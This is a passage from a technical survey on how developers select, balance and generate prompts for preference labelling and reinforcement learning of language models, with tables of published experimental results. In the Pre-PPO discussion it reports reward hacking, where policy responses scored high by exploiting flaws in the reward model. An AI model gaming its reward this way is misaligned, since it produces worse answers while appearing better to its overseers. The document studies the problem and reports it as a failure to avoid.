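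A correct reference answer avoids this problem. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that compares a response with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is the known answer. For other tasks, another reward model chooses the best of several responses from the supervised model as the reference. On these tasks, a low score shows how far a typical response falls below the best one sampled, which is closer to a measure of the spread in response quality than of the prompt's difficulty.

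The most direct measure is the failure rate. The policy responds to a prompt K times, a checker marks each response right or wrong, and the proportion of wrong responses is the difficulty. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used five responses per prompt for school mathematics and ten for a puzzle task. Such small samples are imprecise at the extremes. A policy with a 20% chance of success will fail all five attempts 33% of the time and all ten 11% of the time, so many prompts with a measured failure rate of 100% are ones the policy can sometimes answer correctly.

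Applied to the two example prompts, with illustrative figures, the measures disagree about which is harder:

| Measure | Needed before labelling | Birthday | Domino | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intent tags | One model call | 7 | 1 | Birthday |
| Model's rating, out of 15 | One model call | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| IFD with a bare answer | An answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | Domino |
| IFD with a worked solution | An answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
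| Stronger model's lead, if it succeeds | Two responses, a reward model | 0.1 | 5 | Domino |
| Stronger model's lead, if both fail | Two responses, a reward model | 0.1 | 0 | Birthday, barely |
| Score against a reference | A response, a reference, a reward model | 0.5 | 0.1 | Domino |
| Failure rate over ten responses | Ten responses, a checker | 0% | 90% | Domino |

If a better policy solved the domino prompt every time, the prompt's failure rate would fall to zero, but its tag count would still be 1. Measures like tag count can therefore be used to sort a pool once, whereas failure rates go out of date as the policy improves.

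### Success rate and reward spread

For tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, difficulty determines the reward spread exactly. Let the reward R be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is p. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, R² always equals R, so the average of R² is also p. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), has slope 1 − 2p, so it peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2. It is 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. Ranking by variance therefore puts prompts the policy always fails at the bottom along with those it always gets right, and it can't separate a prompt the policy usually fails from one it usually gets right.

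Preference variance follows the same curve. Two independent responses differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). If the reward model scores right answers d higher than wrong ones, then

PVar = 2p(1 − p) · (σ(d) − 1/2)²

With p = 1/2 and a very large d, this approaches the ceiling of 0.125 given earlier.

### Difficulty in training on checkable tasks

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to GRPO training on mathematics problems. The policy answers each problem 16 times. The trainer keeps problems with a success rate in a range such as 0.2 to 0.8 and draws more until the batch is full. The filter raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training with the filter overtook plain GRPO in fewer than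 half the training steps.

The timing of the measurement mattered. When Bae and colleagues selected problems only once, before training, using the 3-billion-parameter model's initial success rates, the average score was 26.3, the same as with no filter. Selecting once using a larger model's success rates gave 28.4.

Their theoretical argument is less secure than the experiments. They state that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial policy and the best policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β again sets the penalty for drift. The proof drops terms that are small only when β is large. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.3, but the claimed minimum is 12.5. For the same β, the exact divergence is largest, at 6.7, when p is about 0.1. By this measure, the policy has the most left to learn from prompts that it usually fails. The case for p = 1/2 is only about how strong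 the training signal is at a given moment.

This helps explain why Pikus and colleagues got their best results from the hardest problems. They ranked the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, by the initial model's success rate, then used GRPO to train the model on different tenths of the ranking. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
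|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

With Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had both right and wrong answers in the group, compared with 4% on the easiest tenth. As the policy learns, a problem it initially solves 10% of the time passes through a 50% success rate, whereas one that starts at 50% moves towards 100% and stops contributing to training.

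The large differences are between training on hard problems and training on easy ones. Training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, and difficulty made little difference for Llama, which started out much weaker at these problems. Pikus and colleagues report better results on a harder competition, 40.0% against 33.3% for the untrained model, but the test has only 15 questions, so the gap is one question. Although they present the method as a way to spend an annotation budget, they needed the correct answer to every problem to measure the success rates.

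### Why the rule carries over only partly to preference labels

Most prompts that receive preference labels have no right answer, so p is undefined unless someone sets a standard for an acceptable response. A preference label can still be useful when both responses meet that standard or both fail it, because one may be better than the other. A model might write an acceptable birthday message every time, for example, and still have room to improve.

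Even where a success rate exists, preference training uses it differently from GRPO. GRPO learns from whatever group of responses the policy produces, whereas a preference pair needs only one good response and one bad one, which a developer can search for. If the success rate p is 0.05, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.0475, less than a fifth of its maximum, but a sample of 64 responses still has a 96% chance of containing at least one success and one failure. If the sample contains no success, the developer can use a stronger model's response as the chosen one. Hard prompts therefore take more work to turn into pairs, but the resulting pairs need not be weak.

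When no checker is available, a judge model can partly replace it. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, the judge compares two of the policy's responses and labels a prompt too easy only if they are equally good and neither has a meaningful weakness. The second condition prevents a prompt from counting as mastered when both responses fail. Reward spread alone cannot distinguish that case from mastery.

### Evidence from preference training

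Hu and colleagues built their pipeline around hard prompts, but their experiments don't show that this choice helped, because they applied the prompt filter to all the data they compared. The filter also removed so few prompts that it did more to exclude the easiest ones than to select hard ones.

Shen and colleagues, at ByteDance, tested difficulty more directly and on a far larger scale. They added five million new prompts to an original one million and trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a reward for each response. The larger set did not improve performance, which peaked at about 3,500 steps and then declined. About 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the policy's responses above the references. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model,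 a failure called reward hacking. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Pre-PPO keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million prompts. It first normalises scores within each domain, because creative writing and mathematics have different score distributions. Pre-PPO raised the overall score of a 150-billion-parameter model from 34.0 to 35.1 on the harder of two internal test sets, using prompts selected with a model of about 25 billion parameters. The smaller model trained with Pre-PPO matched the baseline for 2,000 steps, then kept improving while the baseline levelled off. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

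The gain is modest, and the main experiments don't include a random tenth of the prompts for comparison. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from difficulty. Shen and colleagues suggest that a low score can mean either that the policy performs poorly on the prompt or that it hasn't learned to exploit the reward model's errors there.

If the second explanation is right, the prompts that Pre-PPO avoids may be worth labeling. Pre-PPO chooses prompts for training against a fixed reward model, so it makes sense to avoid those on which that model is easy to exploit. But the reward model is wrong on those prompts, and new labels could correct it. A developer might leave a high-scoring prompt out of reinforcement learning and still send it to annotators.

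### Moderate difficulty and its limits

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, varied the complexity of prompts while controlling many other factors that could affect the result. They defined 23 requirements that a program can check, such as ending with a one-sentence summary or using no word longer than a set length. A Llama model then wrote 48,000 prompts, about a third with four requirements, a third with five and a third with six. Each response's score was the fraction of requirements it met.

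Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on sets of equal size, with the same number of distinct prompts at each level. The chosen response always missed one requirement and met two or three more than the rejected one. Some pairs came from 64 independent responses, and others came from a tree search, which produces two responses with the same opening.

Each cell below gives two scores in percent. The first is the score on IFEval, a benchmark with at most three checkable requirements per prompt. The second is the share of responses that meet every requirement on a new test with six requirements per prompt. Before training, the model scored 71.7 on IFEval and 7.3 on the new test.

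| Training pairs | Four requirements | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, gap of three | 79.7 / 14.3 | 79.5 / 14.7 | 77.8 / 12.3 |
| Independent, gap of two | 79.4 / 14.8 | 78.6 / 13.6 | 76.7 / 12.9 |
| Same opening, gap of three | 78.9 / 14.4 | 78.7 / 14.3 | 78.1 / 14.5 |
| Same opening, gap of two | 79.1 / 15.7 | 77.5 / 15.2 | 77.2 / 12.8 |

Training on prompts with six requirements gave the worst IFEval score in every row. In three of the four rows it also gave the worst result on the six-requirement test, so the most complex prompts weren't the best training data even for equally complex ones. These prompts also yielded fewer usable pairs, because the policy rarely met enough of the requirements.

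Kim and colleagues conclude that moderately difficult prompts are best, but their "moderate" prompts, which had four requirements, were the easiest they trained on. They didn't train on prompts with one, two or three requirements, so the experiment can't show that moderate prompts are better than easy ones. Four requirements were also hard for this policy. Before training, it met every requirement on 28% of test prompts with four requirements, 14% of those with five and 7% of those with six. If its success rate p was similar on the training prompts, p(1 − p) was about 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07, and the easiest prompts had the success rate closest to one half.

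The fixed gap may also have put the complex prompts at a disadvantage, because a gap of three covers three-quarters of the requirements in a prompt with four but only half of those in a prompt with six. Kim and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that pairs with a wider gap trained better models, so the smaller relative gap could account for some of the loss.

### Hard prompts and wrong labels

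The main objection to labelling the hardest prompts is that people and judge models are most likely to mislabel them. An annotator can easily see that a birthday message doesn't mention the cake. But if two confidently written solutions to the domino problem end in 31,529 and 31,259, an annotator who can't do the calculation may choose the one that reads better.

None of these experiments measured how labelling errors rise with difficulty. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the pairs they discarded after human labelling came mostly from hard prompts. Mislabelling can't be the whole problem, because in Kim and colleagues' experiments a program checked every requirement and the most complex prompts still did worst. A later section covers work that also found harm from hard preference pairs. Hard prompts succeeded most clearly in Pikus and colleagues' experiments, which used problems with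 answer keys, where labelling errors rarely arise.

The earlier formula for the DPO gradient gives a rough estimate of how much such errors weaken the training signal. If the labeller prefers the better response with probability q, a pair's gradient at the start of training is on average proportional to q − 1/2. If q is 0.95 on an easy prompt and 0.65 on a hard one, the values are 0.45 and 0.15, so learning the correct preference on the hard prompt would have to be three times as valuable to justify the same spending. If five people label the hard pair independently and the majority decides, the label is right 76% of the time, which recovers only part of the loss and costs five times as much.

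## Covering topics, tasks and users

Coverage is how well the labelled set as a whole represents the topics, tasks and users that the model will encounter. A developer can measure uncertainty, reward spread or difficulty one prompt at a time, but ten thousand prompts could all score well on those measures and still include nothing about medicine and nothing in Hindi.

Coverage can only be judged against a target set of requests. The target can be what users ask now, which a developer can estimate from logs, or what they will ask in a year or two, when the model can do more or has reached new countries. It can also be the requests on which a bad answer does the most harm, even if few people make them.

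Logs of past requests are a poor guide to future ones, because people ask for what they think a model can do. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by April 2023. Annotators often found the two responses to these prompts about equally good. The researchers suggest one possible reason, which is that users kept their requests simple because models were still weak in languages other than English. A developer who chose prompts to match this collection would be training a model for the requests people thought worth making in early 2023.

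### Matching traffic or sharing labels equally

Suppose a chatbot's users ask for help with writing (81% of requests), programming (9%), translation (9%) and medicine doses (1%), and the developer can afford 1,600 labels. Suppose also that after n labels on a topic, the model gets a fraction 1/√n of requests on that topic wrong, the same rate at which APO's guaranteed gap shrinks, and that labels on one topic don't improve the model on any other. The table gives the number of labels for each topic under four plans, with the error rate in brackets.

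| Topic | Match traffic | Equal labels | Lowest average error | Lowest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,296 (2.8%) | 400 (5%) | 1,056 (3.1%) | 732 (3.7%) |
| Programming | 144 (8.3%) | 400 (5%) | 244 (6.4%) | 169 (7.7%) |
| Translation | 144 (8.3%) | 400 (5%) | 244 (6.4%) | 169 (7.7%) |
| Medicine doses | 16 (25%) | 400 (5%) | 56 (13.4%) | 530 (4.3%) |
| Errors per 100 requests | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
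| Same, with a medicine error counted 50 times | 16.3 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 6.6 |

When labels are allocated to topics in proportion to traffic, the average training loss estimates the average loss over users' requests. Giving every topic the same number of labels minimizes the error on the worst topic. Neither plan gives users the fewest errors overall. The first hundred labels on a topic help more than the last hundred, so moving some labels from a large topic such as writing to smaller topics reduces total errors.

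The last two plans come from minimizing the total harm, Σ wₖhₖ/√nₖ, for a fixed number of labels. Here wₖ is topic k's share of requests, hₖ is the harm done by one error and nₖ is the number of labels. Setting the derivatives equal gives

nₖ ∝ (wₖhₖ)^(2/3)

If every error is equally harmful, medicine gets 56 labels. If an error about a dose is 50 times as harmful as any other, medicine gets 530, more than an equal split would give it. To plan for future requests, the developer would replace wₖ with a forecast. The weakest assumption is that topics don't affect each other, and experiments described below contradict it.

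### Quotas, clusters, duplicates and tags

The most direct way to get a target mix of prompts is to use a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories. A developer writes the list, has a model assign every prompt in the pool to a category, sets a quota for each category and draws prompts at random until the quotas are full. If a category has too few prompts, someone has to find or write more. Wang and colleagues used a version of this called stratified sampling, choosing WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and ShareGPT prompts by language.

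Quotas make the target explicit, but the number of quotas grows quickly. With 300 topics, 13 languages and three levels of difficulty, there are 11,700 combinations, so 40,000 labels would provide an average of fewer than four for each. The choice of categories also matters. In experiments on pre-training, which comes before preference labeling, *Topic Over Source* (2025) found that one weighting rule raised average benchmark scores by 1.18 points over random sampling when applied to topics, but by only 0.31 when applied to sources.

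Clustering groups prompts without a predefined list of categories. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm such as k-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

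He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TeleChat Technical Report*, combined the two approaches to choose prompts for a reward model. They sorted prompts into 300 categories and clustered those within each category. They set the number of clusters with the elbow method, which adds clusters until another one barely reduces the distances between prompts and their cluster centres. From each cluster they took the most typical prompt, the one nearest the centre, and added others at random for variety. They used the remaining prompts for reinforcement learning.

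Taking one prompt per cluster gives a cluster of 20 prompts the same weight as a cluster of 20,000. This is close to the equal-labels plan, except that the embedding model's distances define the topics. Sampling each cluster in proportion to its size would return to the traffic-matching plan.

Removing near-duplicates usually comes first. A common method splits each prompt into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs two prompts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. "Translate this sentence into French: I am hungry" and the same prompt ending in "thirsty" share five of seven three-word runs, a similarity of 0.71, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.7 would drop one. "How do you say 'I am hungry' in French?" is the first request in different words but shares only one of twelve runs with it, so catching that kind of repeat takes embeddings.

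Even carefully built datasets contain repeats. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found about 6,000 duplicated prompts in the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, though each copy had a different pair of responses. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, concludes from trials that enlarging DPO data by repeating prompts doesn't necessarily improve the result. But removing duplicates discards information about how often people ask for something. If users request the same thing 5,000 times, a developer aiming at current traffic should keep one copy and record the count, after checking that the requests didn't come from one program.

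Tags divide prompts more finely than categories, because one prompt can have many tags. InsTag's selection method sorts the pool by number of tags and works down the list, keeping a prompt only if it has at least one tag that no kept prompt has. For example, after keeping a request to translate a French poem, tagged "translation", "French" and "poetry", it would skip a later request tagged only "translation" and "French" but keep a tax question. When no remaining prompt adds a tag, the method clears its record of tags and starts another pass.

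### The prompts in public preference datasets

OpenAI set an early pattern with InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, by drawing most of its preference prompts from customers' requests. The prompts roughly matched traffic, except that a cap of 200 per user limited any one user's influence. Nearly half of the prompts were requests to write something.

*Tulu 3* (2024) combined preference prompts from the model's supervised tuning data, unused parts of the same datasets, UltraFeedback, and sets written for particular skills, such as coding, mathematics and following exact instructions. Prompts the model had not seen in supervised tuning gave slightly better results than reused ones.

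The two mixes below show how much current datasets can differ. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 human-labeled samples, and the *Olmo 3* figures are for the DPO prompts of its Instruct model.

| Share of prompts | HelpSteer3-Preference | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| General requests and chat | 46.0% | 11.8% |
| Exact instruction following | No separate group | 16.1% |
| Code | 21.9% | 16.0% |
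| Mathematics and science | 12.2% | 23.9% |
| Languages other than English | 19.9% | 2.5% |
| Safety | Unsafe prompts removed | 10.3% |
| Synthetic multi-turn chats | No separate group | 3.8% |
| Other and mixed sources | None | 15.6% |

The code and multilingual groups in HelpSteer3-Preference follow the mix of languages in ShareGPT. Python makes up 38.2% of the code prompts, and Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual ones. The multilingual group's 13 languages include Dutch and Polish but not Hindi or Arabic, which have far more speakers.

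The *Olmo 3* team built the Instruct model for everyday use, citing evidence that people mostly ask for advice and information. Yet about 40% of its preference prompts concern code, mathematics or science, and WildChat supplies under 12%, far below the 35% cap. In practice the team aimed for benchmark performance, comparing mixes by their average score on nine benchmarks, of which only AlpacaEval 2 tests ordinary chat.

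### Covering people as well as topics

Two datasets can cover the same topics but reflect very different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages. Of these volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators first responded to preset prompts from a set of 1,146, which professionals had translated from English, so the researchers could compare many people's answers to the same prompt. Annotators then wrote their own prompts, which brought the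 dataset closer to real use.

A model wrote the preset prompts, under instructions to avoid physical and mental health, politics, online safety and several other subjects. Any coverage of these subjects therefore has to come from the annotators' own prompts, even though bad answers do the most harm on many of them. The sample of annotators also has gaps. In India 69% of the annotators were men, people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and everyone had to know some English. Because of these gaps, Zhang and colleagues also released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

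A survey of 15,000 people in five countries suggests that, for everyday prompts, setting quotas for more countries may add languages without adding many new preferences. Participants read everyday requests and chose between responses that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Opinions varied widely within each country, but their distributions were similar across the five countries. The researchers think this is because the requests weren't political.

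Varied prompts and annotators can reveal a preference only if the responses allow someone to express it. Zhang and colleagues took the prompts of PRISM, an earlier dataset with diverse annotators and value-laden topics, and changed only the responses. A GPT-4o judge labelled the pairs according to one set of values at a time, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on them with DPO. For traditional values, the trained model beat the original in 49% of comparisons when one model had written the responses independently, 56% when 21 models had, and 81% when one model had written four responses at once under instructions to represent diverse values. The judge also scored the results, so these figures measure how well the trained model learned the judge's labels, not whether people with traditional values liked it more.

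### What changes when a topic is cut

*Olmo 3* provides the best controlled evidence on topics. The team started from a near-uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, removed one group at a time, and trained with DPO. In other runs, it combined 50,000 prompts from the sample with 50,000 from a single group. The average covers all nine benchmarks. HumanEval tests coding and MATH tests mathematics.

| Prompts | Average | HumanEval | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
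|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 82.1 | 29.8 |
| Near-uniform sample | 54.3 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 79.3 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 75.8 | 40.6 |
| Without mathematics | 54.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 39.6 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 39.3 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 75.2 | 34.8 |
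| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 35.4 |
| Without miscellaneous and unused prompts | 48.3 | 38.6 | 65.3 | 74.1 | 31.2 |
| Extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 65.9 | 76.0 | 36.3 |
| Extra mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 78.4 | 42.6 |
| Extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 76.9 | 44.7 |

AlpacaEval fell by 6.1 points when chat prompts were removed, IFEval by 4.1 without instruction-following prompts, and HumanEval by 2.6 without code prompts. But each of these scores fell further when some other group was removed. The coding score fell most without the miscellaneous prompts, and adding code lowered HumanEval by 16.8 points. Removing mathematics prompts hardly changed the MATH score.

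The eleven DPO mixes also rank in exactly the same order on HumanEval, which tests programming, and AlpacaEval, which tests everyday requests. If the prompts' topics were driving the results, the two rankings should sometimes differ. Some general effect of training, such as how far DPO moved the model from its starting point, seems to explain more of the variation than the topics do.

Adding a particular group of prompts has much more predictable effects in supervised tuning. *Olmo 3* added single groups to a supervised mix for the older OLMo 2. Extra mathematics raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0, and extra WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2. In supervised tuning the model imitates an answer on the topic, whereas in DPO it learns from the contrast between two answers. *Olmo 3* found that a prompt's topic does not reliably indicate what that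 contrast will teach. For example, two programs written for the same prompt may differ mainly in how clearly their comments explain the code.

Multi-turn prompts seem to have a small benefit, limited to later turns of a conversation. *AIR* (He et al.) compared single-turn prompts with multi-turn conversations and found that the conversations slightly improved second-turn answers on MT-Bench but did not improve results on single-turn benchmarks.

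These results undermine the assumption in the four-topic example that labels help only their own topic. Coverage still matters, since nearly every cut lowered the average, but a developer can't fix a weak topic simply by raising its quota. *Olmo 3* tested nine mixes designed by judgement and chose the one with the best results. That mix beat near-uniform sampling, although the best of nine will usually look somewhat better than it is.

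### Variety and poor prompts

A rule that rewards variety picks the prompts least like the rest of the pool, which are often garbled text, spam or a page of film script with no request. BAL-PM's entropy term and a search for unseen tags both have this weakness. In RIP's comparison, choosing prompts for the greatest variety of tags lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate but raised the scores on the other two benchmarks.

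The usual approach is to remove unusable prompts before selecting for variety. *Olmo 3* filtered one new batch of WildChat prompts from 74,997 to 36,417 before mixing them with other sources. InsTag drops rare tags, so an odd prompt can't be selected just because it has a tag that no other prompt has. Choosing the prompt nearest a cluster's centre also avoids most outliers, although the randomly chosen extras still include some.

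Whether the quality cut-off applies to the whole pool or within each topic matters more than the order of these steps. Reward models score some kinds of request lower than others, so a single cut-off for the whole pool can remove every prompt from a topic that the quotas were supposed to protect. Dropping the lowest-scoring prompts within each topic avoids this, but it keeps some prompts in weak topics that a single cut-off would have removed.

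## Writing new prompts that target a model's weaknesses

A fixed pool of prompts becomes less useful as the policy improves. The policy gets more of the checkable problems right in all of its attempts, and GRPO learns nothing from those problems. DPO gives little weight to pairs on which the policy already strongly favors the chosen response. More prompts from the same users may not help much if the policy can already handle most of what they ask. The alternative is to find out where the model fails and write prompts for those areas.

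Even a 100% failure rate doesn't show that a prompt is worth training on. A small policy may fail a problem about covering a board with dominoes because it counts badly, which practice could fix. It may fail a research problem because the skill is out of reach for a model of its size. And it will always fail "In how many ways can 21 dominoes cover this board?" if the user never describes the board.

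Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, try to separate these cases for mathematics problems. They train a policy with reinforcement learning and record its accuracy on each problem after every epoch. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50% and tends to fall. A broken problem could also meet this definition, so they use the failed problems only as a source of concepts. A larger Llama model recombines these concepts into new problems, and it writes more problems for the branches of mathematics where the policy fails more often. If the policy fails 30% of geometry problems and 10% of algebra problems, geometry gets three times as many new problems as algebra.

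Each new problem must then pass several checks. Two models rate whether it is accurate and solvable. A reasoning model answers it several times, and the problem is kept only if at least half of the answers agree, which removes many broken problems. The policy must also solve it between 25% and 75% of the time, which removes problems that are too hard or too easy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 56.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for one trained equally long on the original problems alone. The gain for a 3-billion-parameter model was only 2.5 points. Both gains combine the effects of having more problems and of aiming them at weaknesses.

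### Regret and how eva estimates it

Most preference prompts have no correct answer to check, so the developer needs another measure of weakness. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, use regret in their method eva, which they describe as a game between a creator that writes prompts and a solver that answers them. The solver is the policy. Its regret on a prompt x is

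regret(x) = average reward of the best possible policy − average reward of the current policy

The solver is trained to reduce regret, and the creator searches for prompts on which regret is high. In an ideal version of the game, the solver would end up with the lowest possible worst-case regret. One advantage of regret over failure rate is that it doesn't lead the creator to choose impossible prompts. Even the best possible policy gets a low reward on such a prompt, so the gap between its reward and the solver's is close to zero.

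Regret is measured against the best possible policy, which is unknown, so eva estimates it from the rewards of several responses sampled from the current policy. For DPO training on pairs, the estimate is the highest reward minus the lowest. When the model generates new responses throughout training, the estimate is the highest reward minus the average.

The example below uses four prompts and invented scores out of 10. The creator draws each prompt with a probability equal to its gap divided by the sum of the four gaps, which is 10.

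| Prompt | Scores of six responses | Gap | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 8.5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| COBOL payroll routine to Rust | 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | 60% |
| Dominoes on a 6 × 7 board | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Film script with no request | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 30% |

If the creator draws the COBOL prompt, a language model rewrites it. The rewriting instructions may ask for an extra constraint, more depth, more specific details, more reasoning steps or a new prompt on a related subject. One rewrite might require the Rust program to reproduce COBOL's decimal rounding and include tests for negative overtime. The policy writes six responses to the new prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst responses. The next round measures the gaps again with the updated policy.

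The estimate misses some of the largest weaknesses. If a perfect answer scores 9, the true regret is about 7.9 on the domino prompt and 3.8 on the COBOL prompt, but the domino prompt is no more likely to be drawn than the prompt about the capital of Australia. Ye and colleagues count this as a strength, since eva then favors tasks just beyond what the policy can reliably do. But uniformly bad responses produce the same estimate whether the prompt is impossible or the policy needs to see one good answer. The film script prompt also has a 30% chance of being drawn, because vague prompts can produce wide gaps.

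The creator is a fixed procedure that scores, samples and rewrites prompts. Ye and colleagues do not train it to maximize regret because that could make training unstable.

### Results with Gemma-2-9B

Ye and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as the reward model. A first round of ordinary DPO raised the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%. The creator then drew a quarter of the prompts and made four rewrites of each. A second round on a mixture of 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals raised the win rate to 60.1%. When the second round instead used 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, mostly written by people, the win rate reached 59.8%.

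They repeated the comparison with three other ways of training on preference pairs. All figures are Arena-Hard win rates in percent.

| Training method | First round | Second round, new human prompts | Second round, eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 |

With DPO, eva matched new human prompts but didn't clearly beat them, which could still save a developer from collecting another 10,000. The strongest evidence that eva can reduce the need for human prompts comes from RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that generates responses throughout training. Starting from 10,000 human prompts, RLOO with eva reached 62.4% after training on 30,000 prompts in total, while ordinary RLOO needed 60,000 human prompts to reach 62.7%.

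The improvement nearly disappears on AlpacaEval 2. With DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 55.0% after the first round, 55.4% after eva and 55.7% after the new human prompts. The model's average answer length on Arena-Hard rose from 651 to 733 with eva and to 718 with human prompts, so longer answers may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain. Eva may also help more on Arena-Hard because it makes prompts more complex, and Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests.

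Later rounds added less, raising the win rate to 62.0% and then 62.2%, while a third round on new human prompts reached 61.2%. With 20,000 prompts per round, training on human prompts gave 53.2%, 47.0% and 46.8% in successive rounds, whereas three rounds of eva after the first DPO round gave 59.5%, 60.0% and 61.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the falling scores on human prompts reflect a loss of plasticity, in which a network learns less readily after long training. The decline is not good evidence that a pool of prompts runs out, because it didn't occur with 10,000 prompts per round.

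### How much comes from choosing and how much from rewriting

Each row below gives results for a second round of DPO, starting from the same DPO model, which scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard and 55.0 on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled).

| Prompts for the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gaps, not rewritten | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| Sampled by gap, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Uniform choice, rewritten | 57.5 | 53.4 |
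| Sampled by reward variance, rewritten | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Sampled by high average reward, rewritten | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Sampled by low average reward, rewritten | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Sampled by inverted gap, rewritten | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| Widest gaps, rewritten | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| Sampled by best minus average, rewritten | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Sampled by best minus second best, rewritten | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Sampled by best minus worst, rewritten (eva) | 60.1 | 55.4 |

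Rewriting uniformly selected prompts accounts for 5.9 points of eva's 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard, and sampling by gap adds the other 2.6. With the sampling method held fixed, rewriting adds 4.8 points. The rewriting instructions matter about as much as the choice of prompts. Asking only for more complexity gave 60.6%, asking for better quality gave 58.7%, and writing independent variations gave 57.2%.

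Inverting the gap so that the creator favored prompts whose responses scored nearly the same removed almost all of the improvement. This fits the evidence that near ties make poor training pairs. The smaller differences are less reliable, because the set-up specifies a single random seed and, as in RIP's experiments, Arena-Hard scores can be uncertain by about two points even for one trained model.

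These results seem to conflict with RIP's filters, which discard prompts with wide gaps, possibly because rewriting repairs some of those prompts. Instructions to add constraints and specific details could make a vague request clear, and the wide-gap prompts did much better after rewriting. But no experiment measured how many prompts became clearer.

### Why variance did so much worse than the gap

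Sampling prompts by reward variance led to a score 5.3 points lower on Arena-Hard than sampling by the gap, although variance and the gap both measure reward spread. Ye and colleagues report that the two measures are only weakly correlated in their data and argue that prompts with the same variance can have very different gaps.

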